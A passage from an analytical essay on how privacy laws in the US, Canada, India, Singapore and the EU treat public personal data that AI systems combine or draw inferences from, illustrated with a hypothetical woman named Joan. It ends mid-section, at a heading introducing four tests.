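Kiley's letter had suggested two objections. The first was that a company does not "collect" an inference it generates itself. Bonta and Lee replied that the act covers information collected *about* a consumer, not just *from* her. The second was that inferences may be trade secrets. Bonta and Lee accepted that the act doesn't force companies to reveal trade secrets, but distinguished the algorithm, which may be a trade secret, from its individual results. A company that refuses a request on this ground must explain why, and a blanket claim that the information is proprietary is not enough.

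The opinion is persuasive rather than binding on courts, and its argument is incomplete. When Bonta and Lee wrote it, the exemption in force covered only government records. They said that the 2020 amendments would not change their conclusions, but did not work through an inference drawn entirely from newspapers or from a person's own posts. A company could argue that such sources are no longer personal information, so inferences drawn only from them aren't either. We think Bonta and Lee's conclusion is the better one, since the act's list describes types of information and doesn't distinguish between public and private sources.

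### What this means for an answer about a named person

Suppose a user types Joan's name into a chatbot and it returns her employer and her dog's name. Both facts are public, so California law gives her no rights over the answer. An amendment in force since January 2025 makes clear that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it, but public facts that are exempt on a web page remain exempt when they are stored in a model's weights.

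The position changes if a recruitment company has an agent research Joan and saves the agent's conclusion, "probably having fertility treatment", in her candidate file. The company has inferred a health condition and put it in a profile, so on the opinion's reasoning Joan can demand to see it, even if every page the agent read was public.

If Joan's manager asks a chatbot the same question out of curiosity, it is harder to say who owes her anything. The manager has profiled her, but the act does not apply to him. The developer's system drew the inference, but it did so to answer a customer, not to predict Joan's behavior. The developer could compare itself to the company that worked out the ZIP code, though that comparison weakens if the developer stores the conversation and uses it later. The opinion predates ChatGPT and does not discuss a company whose customers choose which inferences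 it draws.

It also covers only inferences that somebody has already made. A model that can guess the ages and home towns of millions of people contains no list of those guesses, so there is nothing to show a person who asks for hers. Bonta and Lee did not address links between accounts. "Joan is slowhound" is a conclusion from evidence, but it identifies a person rather than stating an ordinary characteristic like "homeowner". The link would probably be covered once a company used it to add the complaint to Joan's file, because the file would then describe her health.

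Even if Joan can see an inference, she may not be able to have it deleted. Bonta and Lee summarize the act's right to delete as covering information that a business collected from the consumer, and an inference drawn from web pages and other people's posts was not collected from her. Since 2023 she has been able to ask a company to correct inaccurate information, which helps if the inference is wrong. If it is right, she can read it and stop the company from selling it, but the company can keep it.

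### Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act exempts nearly the same public data as California's law, including information obtained from someone to whom the consumer disclosed it without restricting the audience. But Virginia's exemption makes no exception for biometric data, and the act's definition of personal data does not mention inferences. A Virginian could argue that a conclusion about her health is "linked" to her, as the definition requires, but Virginia has no equivalent of the California opinion to support her.

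Colorado's exemption is narrower. It covers government records, and information that a company reasonably believes the consumer herself lawfully made available to the public, but it has no separate category for the media. Pages that Joan's club and the charity published on their own initiative would therefore remain personal data. Colorado's rules also regulate "sensitive data inferences", which are conclusions about matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation that a company draws from personal data, "alone or in combination with other data". Companies generally need consent to process these inferences.

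Of the laws compared here, Colorado's comes closest to describing Joan's problem. If a company concluded from the club's results and the forum complaint that she was having fertility treatment, it would be combining personal data with other data to infer something about her health. But if it drew that conclusion only from things she had posted herself, it could argue that it had used no personal data.

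Connecticut amended its law in 2025, and the changes took effect in July 2026. People there can now ask to see the inferences a company has derived from their personal data. The amendments also removed biometric data from the public-data exemption if a company collected it without consent. The new right may not cover inferences drawn only from public pages, because Connecticut also excludes public information from its definition of personal data. Bonta and Lee would include those inferences.

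All three states also define a consumer as somebody acting in a private capacity, not as an employee, so Joan probably could not use these laws against her employer for what it does with her data in that role.

### Canada's short list

Canadian law requires companies to get consent to collect, use or disclose personal information, with an exception for public sources listed in a federal regulation. These are telephone directories, professional and business directories, public registries, court records, and publications such as magazines, books and newspapers. For most of these, the company's use must relate directly to the reason the information appears there. A company may use a professional directory to contact an accountant about accounting, but not to study accountants' private lives. Information in a publication is exempt only if the person it describes provided it.

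The regulators applied this list to Clearview AI, a US company that has used a program to collect billions of photographs of faces from social media and other public pages. A customer uploads a picture of somebody, and the system returns links to pages with images that may show the same person. A stranger who photographed Joan at a race could find the charity's page this way and learn her name. Her face connects the pages, as the dog's name did in the earlier example.

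In February 2021 Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta found that Clearview had broken their privacy laws. They recommended that it stop serving clients in Canada, stop collecting images of people there, and delete the data it held on them. Clearview had already left the Canadian market in July 2020. The federal commissioner can only make recommendations, but the three provincial regulators issued orders, and Clearview challenged all three in court.

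### The Alberta ruling on free expression

Alberta's exemption covered publications "including" magazines, books and newspapers, and the province's commissioner read this as excluding social media. Clearview argued that such a narrow exemption violated its constitutional right to freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

In May 2025 Justice Feasby of Alberta's Court of King's Bench found the commissioner's reading of the exemption reasonable, but held that it unjustifiably restricted expression when read that way, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. The law firm Blakes explains that he treated Clearview's scraping as expressive because it gathers material for a database that the company provides to customers. Requiring everyone's consent with so narrow an exception amounted to a prohibition.

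His reasoning relied heavily on the example of search engines, which also collect personal information without asking. He thought that people who post without using privacy settings expect search engines to find their posts, and sometimes want them to. In a decision that the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) called a "bombshell", he struck out the words that tied the exemption to traditional publications.

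Clearview still lost because Alberta law also requires a reasonable purpose, with or without consent, and Feasby held that collecting faces in bulk to sell facial recognition was not one. The law firm Dentons noted that companies that scrape the web must still meet this requirement. The ruling treats whether information is public and whether a particular use of it is acceptable as separate questions, which American laws tend to merge. A search engine could therefore be allowed to use Joan's photograph as public information even if a company that wants to identify strangers is not.

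Courts have continued to rule against Clearview. On February 18, 2026, British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld that province's order. The court found it reasonable for the commissioner to conclude that the images were not "publicly available", according to the law firm Torkin Manes. The Court of Quebec also ruled this year that provincial law applied to Clearview. Mach (2026) reports in *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* that on December 4 Alberta's Court of Appeal upheld the findings that the province's law applied to the company and that it had no reasonable purpose. The judges reasoned that Clearview had sold its service in Alberta and built its business so that it could not avoid collecting images of Albertans' faces.

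### The investigation of OpenAI

The same four regulators spent three years investigating how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and published their findings on May 6, 2026. More than 99% of the text for the main training stage came from publicly accessible websites, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

OpenAI did not rely on the public-data exemption in the federal, Alberta and British Columbia laws, and the regulators said it could not have. They distinguished "publicly available" information, a legal category with listed sources, from information that is only "publicly accessible". Anyone can access social media profiles, but they are not on the federal or British Columbia lists. Even after Feasby's ruling, Alberta's exemption applied only if it was reasonable to assume that the person had provided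 the information. A program that copies pages indiscriminately also copies what people have written about others, as in three of Joan's four pages.

OpenAI argued instead that people had given *implied consent*, which a company can infer from the circumstances. It said that the technology was beneficial and that it could not notify everyone whose details appear in trillions of words. It added that it neither organized its datasets by person nor used them to build profiles, and it cited Feasby's remarks on search engines. The regulators answered that people who posted years earlier could not have expected a company to use their words to train a kind of product they had never heard of. They added that someone can edit or remove her own profile, but loses that control once a company has copied it.

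The regulators found the collection too broad. OpenAI had filtered out some categories of site, including, for GPT-4, sites that compile personal information about individuals. That last filter is one of the few measures in the findings aimed directly at aggregation. But OpenAI had not excluded social media or sites for children, and it did not let the regulators inspect its systems to check how well the filters worked.

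Since then OpenAI has retired both models and introduced a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other details before training. It says the tool can distinguish private individuals from public figures. If it works well, a developer could remove Joan's name and keep the president's, which would partly solve a problem with filtering. With her name masked on the staff page, the race results and the caption, the model could not learn to connect her to Biscuit in training, but it could still make the connection by searching the live web. In handling correction requests, OpenAI prompts the model to search the web for current information about the person.

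The regulators then reached different conclusions from the same facts. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved and accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models, because the new measures reduce the risk and the public now knows more about how companies train AI. The British Columbia and Alberta commissioners considered the consent issue unresolved, concluding that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the scraped data and could not. Their statutes set specific conditions for implied consent. In British Columbia, for example, a person must voluntarily provide the information to the organization for a purpose that would be obvious to a reasonable person, unless the organization has given her notice and a chance to refuse. Quebec's regulator also left the consent issue unresolved.

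The federal reasoning is the weakest part of the outcome. Someone who learned in 2026 how chatbots work did not consent in 2012 to training on what was posted then, and there is even less basis for inferring consent if her employer wrote the page. Law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, "Consent is a hot mess." The federal commissioner acknowledged that future datasets will probably still contain old posts and posts by third parties, but expected them to be a small subset. The commissioner also treated growing familiarity with scraping as a reason to permit it, a weakness Nissenbaum saw in any rule based only on what people are used to.

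In a small departure from treating public facts as free to repeat, OpenAI agreed to test a safeguard that would make its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives, even when a current web page contains them.

### India and Singapore

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 does not apply to personal data that the person it concerns has made public or caused to be made public, or that someone else has published under a legal duty. The statute's example is a blogger who posts her personal data on social media while sharing her views. Companies that use this data have no duties to her under the act, whatever they use it for. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, and most of the duties begin eighteen months later.

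The exemption depends on who published the data. It would cover Joan's forum complaint, the most sensitive of the four pages, because she wrote it. The charity's photograph would stay protected unless she had "caused" its publication, perhaps by agreeing to pose. An inference that she is having treatment should also stay protected, since it is data about her that she never published under her name, but the act does not mention inferences.

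Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act covers a wider range of sources, letting an organization collect, use and disclose personal data without consent if it is generally available to the public, no matter who published it. This includes what anyone could observe by reasonably expected means at a place or event open to the public, so it would cover Joan running in a race. The regulator's guidelines also allow an organization to keep using data that was public when it collected it, even if the page has since disappeared. An organization that had already collected the dog's photograph could therefore keep using it after the photograph was deleted.

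But Singapore waives only the consent requirement. Organizations may still use the data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and Clearview failed a similar test in Alberta. Selling a file on Joan's fertility treatment might fail Singapore's test, although every page in the file was public. In India, the purpose would not matter for the complaint itself.

The table compares these laws as they apply to private companies. "Combination" refers to whether combining exempt facts can make the law apply to them or to what they reveal.

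| Law | What is exempt | Does combination matter? | Are inferences covered? | Does purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Government records, widely distributed media, what a person made public or disclosed without restriction; not biometric data collected without her knowledge | Yes, if it produces an inference for a profile | Yes, even from public sources, on the attorney general's reading | Only for inferences |
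| Virginia | Much the same, with no biometric carve-out | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not for exempt data |
| Colorado | Government records and what the person made public | Yes, for sensitive inferences based partly on personal data | Sensitive ones need consent | Not for exempt data |
| Connecticut | Government records, widely distributed media and what the person made public; not biometric data collected without consent | Not expressly | People can see those derived from personal data | Not for exempt data |
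| Canada, federal | Consent only, for listed directories, registries, court records and publications | Through the purpose test | Yes, as information about a person | Yes |
| British Columbia | Consent only, for listed sources such as directories, registries and publications | Through the purpose test | Yes, as information about a person | Yes |
| Alberta | Consent only, for listed sources; the 2025 ruling widened "publication" beyond print-style media | Through the purpose test | Yes, as information about a person | Yes |
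| India | What the person made public, or others published under a legal duty | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not for exempt data |
| Singapore | Consent only, for anything generally available to the public | Through the purpose test | Not expressly | Yes |

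## How does European law treat public personal data gathered in bulk?

If Joan lived in the European Union, a company that exposed her treatment could not defend itself by showing that every page it used was public. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, protects personal data wherever it appears. Her protection still depends partly on how public the page is, especially for details about her health. European judges had been ruling on combined data for decades before the GDPR applied.

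### Three rulings on combined data

In 1983 West Germany planned a census that asked about matters such as religion, occupation and the journey to work. The law also let local authorities compare the answers with their registers of residents. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the questions but struck down the comparison. The judges reasoned that no item of data is trivial once computers process it, because its importance depends on what someone can link it to. They warned that officials could assemble a nearly complete picture of a person who had no way of checking it. They also warned that people unsure what others had recorded about them might stay away from a demonstration. They therefore recognised a right to *informational self-determination*, under which each person decides in principle how others disclose and use their data.

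While that case concerned answers that residents had to give the state, *Google Spain* (2014) concerned information already in print. A search for Mario Costeja González's name brought up two newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to recover social security debts. The notices were lawful, since a ministry had ordered the newspaper to print them. The EU's Court of Justice still held that people can ask Google to remove such links from the results for their name, unless there is a good reason to keep them, such as the person's role in public life. It reasoned that a name search gives anyone "a more or less detailed profile" of a person, using information that would otherwise be very hard or impossible to connect.

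The newspaper could keep the notices online, and people could still find them with other search terms. This is a serious limit for Joan, because even if she got the charity's caption removed from the results for her name, someone who had read the forum complaint and searched for a greyhound called Biscuit would still find it.

In *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, upheld by 15 votes to 2 Finland's decision to stop two companies from publishing personal tax data in bulk. Anyone in Finland may look up other people's taxable income. One company printed the 2002 tax details of 1.2 million people, about a third of the country's taxpayers, and its sister company let customers text a name and receive that person's figures. The tax authority would have supplied data for journalism on certain conditions,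 but the companies paid people to copy it at local tax offices instead. The Court held that a public interest in letting journalists collect large amounts of tax data does not automatically justify publishing it raw and in bulk.

The Finnish companies added nothing to any one person's record. The harm came from making millions of lookups effortless, so the case is about practical obscurity. The ruling went further than the one in the US rap sheet case, which left journalists free to compile the record from courthouses themselves. The Finnish companies lost even though they had gathered their data in a similar way.

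### Why the GDPR covers public data

The Finnish dispute had already reached the EU's Court of Justice in 2008, under the law that the GDPR later replaced. The Court refused to read a general exemption for published information into that law. Such an exemption would have defeated most of the law's purpose, since a government could have ended the protection of any data by publishing it.

The GDPR also covers publicly accessible personal data. A company that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person it describes must tell her the source, including whether it was publicly accessible, a duty that would make no sense if public data were exempt.

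The GDPR requires countries to make allowances for journalism, and it does not apply to purely personal or household activities. It therefore probably doesn't cover a colleague who looks Joan up out of idle curiosity, but probably does cover a manager who looks her up to decide on her promotion. The household exemption does not protect the company whose chatbot the colleague uses, since the GDPR still applies to businesses that supply the means for household activities.

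The "slowhound" complaint is personal data if anyone could identify its writer by means reasonably likely to be used. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on anonymization. According to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), data may still be personal if someone can single out a record, link it to other data, or infer something about an individual. Deleting the username would not make the complaint anonymous by this test, because Biscuit would still link it to Joan.

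The legal definition of personal data therefore covers more data as identification gets cheaper. Ten years ago, a company could have argued that nobody was likely to spend a day unmasking a forum user. That argument is much weaker now that an AI agent can try for a few dollars. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes this breadth, arguing that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

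### Legitimate interest, step by step

Anyone who uses personal data needs one of six legal bases. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted on July 7, rules out consent in nearly all cases because a developer cannot find and ask everyone whose data it collects. Posting something publicly is not consent, nor is a site's failure to block scrapers. Most developers therefore rely on *legitimate interest*, which involves three steps.

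The developer must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. This requirement is usually easy to meet, and the EDPB gives building a conversational assistant as an example of such an interest.

The data must also be *necessary*, meaning that no less intrusive method would work equally well. This test would stop all training if applied to each page separately, because leaving out the charity's caption, or almost any other single page, would not make a model measurably worse. It would permit nearly everything if applied to the whole collection, since a developer that left out all such pages would have little to train on. The EDPB instead asks how the developer chose its sources, and suggests that narrowing the collection may be crucial.

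Finally, the developer must *balance* its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. This is the only step at which the combination of pages can matter much. A developer that weighed Joan's pages separately would have little trouble justifying the use of a staff page, a race result or a photograph of a dog, but the balance looks quite different when they are weighed together with the complaint. The GDPR does not specify whether to weigh pages separately or together, but the EDPB treats scale as a factor and considers that scraping more websites increases the interference with privacy.

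The balance also depends on what people can reasonably expect. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB thinks that people who make something visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to use it. In one of its examples, a platform tells users that outsiders may scrape their posts, so users can expect AI training. In another, the platform forbids scraping and blocks it technically, so users can't reasonably expect their posts to be used this way. The EDPB adds that growing familiarity with generative AI does not mean people expect every use of their personal data. This partly answers the worry that objections to scraping will lapse as people get used to it, which Canada's federal commissioner did less to address.

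If the balance favors the developer, Joan can still object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the developer must then stop using her data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. She can object only if she knows that the developer is using her data. A developer should normally inform each person, but may publish a general notice instead if contacting people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns developers not to rely on this exception routinely. The exception would cover a developer that collected twenty years of forum posts without direct identifiers, but not one that scraped a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses were on the page.

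The EDPB also recommends publishing a searchable list of the scraped web addresses. Joan could then learn that one company held pages from her employer, her running club, the charity and the patients' forum, but not what anyone could deduce from them.

### Health details that nobody stated

The GDPR has stricter rules for *special categories* of data, such as those revealing health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Using them requires a specific exception, such as the person's explicit consent.

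The Court of Justice has held that data can belong to a special category because of what can be inferred from it. In Case C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his interests, and an official website published part of each declaration, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from that name. The Court held that publishing it counted as processing special category data, even though the deduction required "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

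This is close to a rule about aggregation, and it favors Joan. If a recruitment agency's software concludes from her missed races and her posts that she is having fertility treatment, the agency has processed health data, even though no page about her mentions the treatment. In Case C-252/21 (2023), which concerned Meta's tracking of Facebook users across other websites, the Court added that it makes no difference whether the revealed information is correct. Joan would therefore be protected even if the software had confused her with another greyhound owner who was the clinic's patient.

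The GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the Court of Justice has read it narrowly. In Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023), it held that visiting a website does not make anything public, and that clicking a "Like" button does so only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show it to an unlimited number of people. In Case C-446/21 (2024), the privacy activist Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not entitle Meta to combine and analyze other data about his orientation to target advertising at him.

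Joan's case is harder than the other two, because she did choose to post on an open forum. We think the exception still shouldn't apply, because she made public that somebody called "slowhound" was having treatment, while the agency's file records that Joan Petrie is having it. No court seems to have decided this question for a pseudonymous post.

The Meta judgment is a much bigger problem for developers. The Court held that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item is enough for the prohibition to apply. Read literally, that would forbid almost every large scrape of the web.

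### The search engine comparison

The EDPB tries to solve this with *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 case about search engines. Four people had asked Google to remove links to pages containing sensitive information about them. The Court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine must check a sensitive link when the person concerned asks, but need not vet the whole web beforehand.

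The draft lets developers use similar reasoning for sensitive data that they collect by accident, despite their precautions. The processing must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways, and it must be hard or impossible for the developer to tell what sensitive data it has collected. The developer must also take precautions throughout, including filtering before collection, deleting sensitive data on discovery or on a justified request, testing whether such data can be extracted from the model, and monitoring the model's answers after release.

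The comparison with a search engine is weakest on deletion, where people most need help. A search engine can remove a link the same day, whereas the EDPB itself acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. The EDPB also doesn't explain which similarities to a search engine are relevant. The reasoning would not help the recruitment agency, because the agency searched for facts about one person and recorded what it found.

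The most useful precaution for Joan is the filter on a chatbot's answers. If it works, it should block "Joan is probably having fertility treatment" whether the model memorized, found or inferred this. But the draft requires this filter only for special categories of personal data, so it would not stop an answer that combined her address, her habits and the evenings she is out.

### What the draft would do about Joan's pages

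The EDPB warns that mass collection can give a developer very detailed information about people, intentionally or not, and that models may infer more about someone from data about others. It also notes that people may censor themselves if a model could identify anonymous writers, especially a model that can search the web. But its draft contains no test for when combining harmless data becomes too intrusive, and most of the measures apply to one website, one type of data or one page at a time.

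| Suggested measure | Effect on Joan's four pages in a training corpus |
|---|---|
| Filter out details with a recognizable format | Could remove her email address and leave everything else |
| Skip sites that block scrapers | Depends on the four site owners |
| Skip sites on sensitive subjects | Could remove the forum complaint |
| Leave out pages that directly identify people | Removes the staff page, race results and caption, but keeps the complaint |
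| Replace names with placeholders | Hides "Joan Petrie" but keeps Biscuit |
| Let people opt out before collection | Works if she knows about it and lists the sites, including the forum |

Excluding patients' forums would protect her best, since the other three pages reveal little without the complaint, but models would lose useful text about illness. Excluding pages that identify people would also break the link, but models would learn much less about public figures. Neither measure affects an agent that reads the live pages. The draft covers scraping to train or fine-tune models and gives no guidance on such searches, although the GDPR still applies to them.

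Some older European guidance treats combining data as a risk factor in itself. Companies must assess the risks in advance when a use of personal data is likely to endanger people's rights, and regulators' criteria for identifying such uses include matching or combining datasets in a way that people would not reasonably expect. A company that has written this assessment may go ahead if it has reduced the risk enough.

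### Objections from both sides

Privacy groups think the draft is too lenient. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the EDPB that scraping for AI training is "nearly always" unlawful and that the guidelines should make this clearer. It also objects that they leave out data brokers who scrape the web without intending to train a model. Under the draft, a scraper that sells its dataset to a developer is in principle not responsible for how the developer reuses it. EPIC's objection is strong, because the broker gathers the pages but gets no guidance on choosing its sources.

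Industry critics think the draft gives too much weight to robots.txt. In *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Zyte argues that turning a thirty-year-old technical standard into a legal barrier would disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Zyte has an interest in the matter because it sells scraping tools, but its objection about users is fair, since someone like Joan has no say over a site's robots.txt file. The EDPB kept the robots.txt advice in a four-page summary for developers, which Rijo (2026) describes in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*.

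Lawyers have questioned whether developers can comply at all. privacyworld.blog's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but finds that the EDPB's requirements do not always allow for this. For example, developers must be able to show that they have complied for people whose presence in the data they cannot detect. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* notes that developers who are excused from contacting people individually must still publish detailed notices and help people exercise their rights.

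The EDPB took comments until October 30, and we know of no final version yet. While the consultation was open, Baker McKenzie (2026) thought major structural changes were unlikely.

### Do a model's weights contain personal data?

If a model's weights contain personal data, anyone who downloads the model is processing that data, and people could demand that the developer erase or correct it in the weights. If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR still covers the training corpus, the prompts and the answers, but not the model itself.

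Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the second view in a July 2024 discussion paper. The paper argues that a language model stores word fragments and the mathematical relationships between them, which contain no information about individuals, and that extracting training data generally takes disproportionate effort. On this view, Joan's rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and a company may lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

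In December 2024 the EDPB took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. The board holds that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer who claims anonymity must show that the chances of extracting personal data about people in the training corpus, and of obtaining it through ordinary questions, are both insignificant. Regulators are to decide case by case. For serious breaches they may order a developer to delete the data it used unlawfully, or even the model.

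*Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an expert report for the Council of Europe by Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025), describes a chatbot that accused a German journalist of crimes he had only reported on, apparently because his name appeared in so many articles about them.

Barberá and Popa-Fabre also describe research on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that found a pattern of activity inside the model responding specifically to text about Margaret Thatcher, including mentions of her age at death. The GDPR protects only the living, so Thatcher has no rights under it, but a model could hold the same kind of pattern for a politician in office. Weights can therefore contain something specific to one person, though a pattern that responds to text about someone is not itself a list of facts about them.

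The EDPB's position fits the evidence better. A model that gives the right date of birth for most celebrities has retained personal data about them, whatever form that data takes in the weights. Hamburg's view is nearly right for someone like Joan, about whom a model probably retains almost nothing. But the EDPB's test applies to the model as a whole, so retaining data about a few well-known people is enough to make the weights personal data. Joan would then have a right to erasure, but the weights would contain little about her to erase. Neither approach covers what a model infers about strangers from general knowledge, because the weights contain no data about them.

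### Courts and regulators in practice

On May 23, 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer organization's request to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adults on Facebook and Instagram. The ruling came in urgent proceedings and did not finally settle the question. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It noted that users could object or make their posts private, and that Meta would leave out identifiers such as users' names and email addresses.

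The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from combining users' personal data across services without consent. In the ruling on Meta, the judges found no combination because Meta was not joining data about the same individual user from different services. This treats a training corpus as a set of unconnected pages. That is fair for the corpus itself, where nothing would yet connect "slowhound" to Joan, but it leaves out what a model or its users might connect later.

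The judges also relied on *GC and Others* when considering sensitive details that users post about other people. On their reading, the prohibition on processing such details takes effect only when the affected person asks for removal. If Joan's sister wrote about the fertility treatment in a public post, Joan would have to find the post and ask for removal before the law protected her from Meta's training on it.

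Regulators have had mixed success. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly because it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, but an Italian court reportedly annulled the fine in 2026. In 2025 the Dutch regulator concluded that most generative AI models did not comply with the law because of how developers scraped data, according to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026).

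Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, matters most because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes a voluntary system in which companies discuss AI products with the regulator before launch. These talks increased sharply between 2021 and 2025. They can change a product before anyone is harmed, but they produce few public decisions that Joan or her lawyer could cite.

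Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents or similar tools could read, but have now promised not to, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 4, 2026). The regulator was especially concerned about people who write to a user of such a tool without knowing that it reads their messages. It also told companies that they may not train on health data and other special categories unless they comply fully with the GDPR. The companies' promise covers only private messages, so it doesn't protect Joan's four public pages.

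### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change would have made the definition of personal data depend on who holds it, so that information would not be personal for a company that could not itself identify the person. The Court of Justice had already partly accepted this approach in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), which held that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal for everyone who receives it.

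The Commission's definition would have left a serious gap in protection against aggregation. A company could have collected "slowhound"'s posts as non-personal data, even though another company's agent could identify her from them in minutes. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that a definition should specify "what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. National governments agreed to keep the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Attempts to revive the change continue, according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), a summary of a paper by law professor Douwe Korff.

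The Commission also wanted an article confirming that developers may rely on legitimate interest for AI. Governments opposed it in April 2026, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the matter as closed. They had reversed their position by October 21, when the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it supported a new Article 88bis, which would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The article is not yet law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February and must then negotiate with the Council.

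noyb calls the article a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful automatically, including decades-old posts by people who have never used an AI product. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, presents it more modestly, as writing into law a basis that many developers already use but whose legality people dispute. The article refers to the existing provision on legitimate interest, which contains the balancing step, and people would keep their right to object.

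Much therefore depends on how courts would read the article. Joan's position would hardly change if developers still had to balance their interests against everyone else's. But if courts took the article to mean that AI development normally prevails, she would lose most of the benefit of the only step at which a court could consider her four pages together.

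## Do public-data exemptions hold up once aggregation is counted?

Where the law exempts public data, Joan's case against a company could end as soon as the company showed that anyone can open all four pages. That outcome is reasonable if the company repeated something written on one of the pages. It is much harder to defend if the company inferred something that appears on none of them, and few exemptions clearly distinguish between these situations.

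### Why lawmakers exempt public data

The strongest reason is free speech, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011). Pharmacies record which doctors prescribe which drugs. Many sold these records to data miners, whose reports helped drug companies' sales representatives decide which doctors to visit and what to tell them. Vermont barred pharmacies from releasing the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them in marketing, unless the doctor consented. The Court struck down the law by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", and that much of the most valuable speech begins with facts. He saw a strong argument that the records were speech, but did not need to decide, because Vermont had let almost everyone except marketers use them. By that reasoning, a law that stopped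 a chatbot from repeating the charity's caption about Joan would need a very good justification.

Courts are now testing how far this goes in cases about home addresses. In 2020 a disgruntled lawyer used people-search sites to find a New Jersey federal judge's house, and killed her son there. New Jersey responded with Daniel's Law, which lets judges, police officers and prosecutors tell companies to stop disclosing their home addresses and unlisted phone numbers. More than a dozen states have similar laws. West Virginia's version let officials sue without first asking the company to stop. According to *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026), a federal appeals court ruled on October 27 that it was unconstitutional because it restricted speech based on content.

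The constitutionality of New Jersey's Daniel's Law is in doubt. Bibas (2025), in *Petition and Order to Certify Questions of State Law*, wrote for another federal appeals court that the law raised a "difficult First Amendment question", and asked New Jersey's highest court how to interpret it. That court held that officials can win damages without proving anything about the company's state of mind. Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* reports that First Amendment experts think this ruling probably doomed the law. But a lower federal court upheld it in April, even against a Democratic campaign fundraising firm, as Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026) reports. A home address is a single fact, and the danger of publishing a judge's address is obvious. Legislators who wanted to restrict combinations of harmless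 facts would find the danger harder to prove.

Journalism and research are another reason to keep public-data exemptions. According to *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026), a case summary by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, West Virginia's law had no exemption for news and could have discouraged reporting that holds officials to account. A strict rule could also have prevented the studies that revealed how well models unmask Reddit users, because they relied on public archives of posts.

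An exemption is also easy to administer. A small firm knows whether it needed a password to open a page, but it cannot know what that page might reveal when combined with billions of others.

The last reason is that there is no secret to protect. In 2009 a California appeals court heard the case of a woman who had posted an ode about the town of Coalinga on MySpace. A man had then disclosed her last name. The judges held that no reasonable person would expect privacy in the post. Her page carried her picture, so her identity as the author was already public, and he had only publicized it further. The same reasoning would defeat any complaint Joan made about the staff page.

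### Four tests for a combination

The judges and scholars who have nevertheless protected combined facts relied mainly on four considerations, and each can serve as a test.

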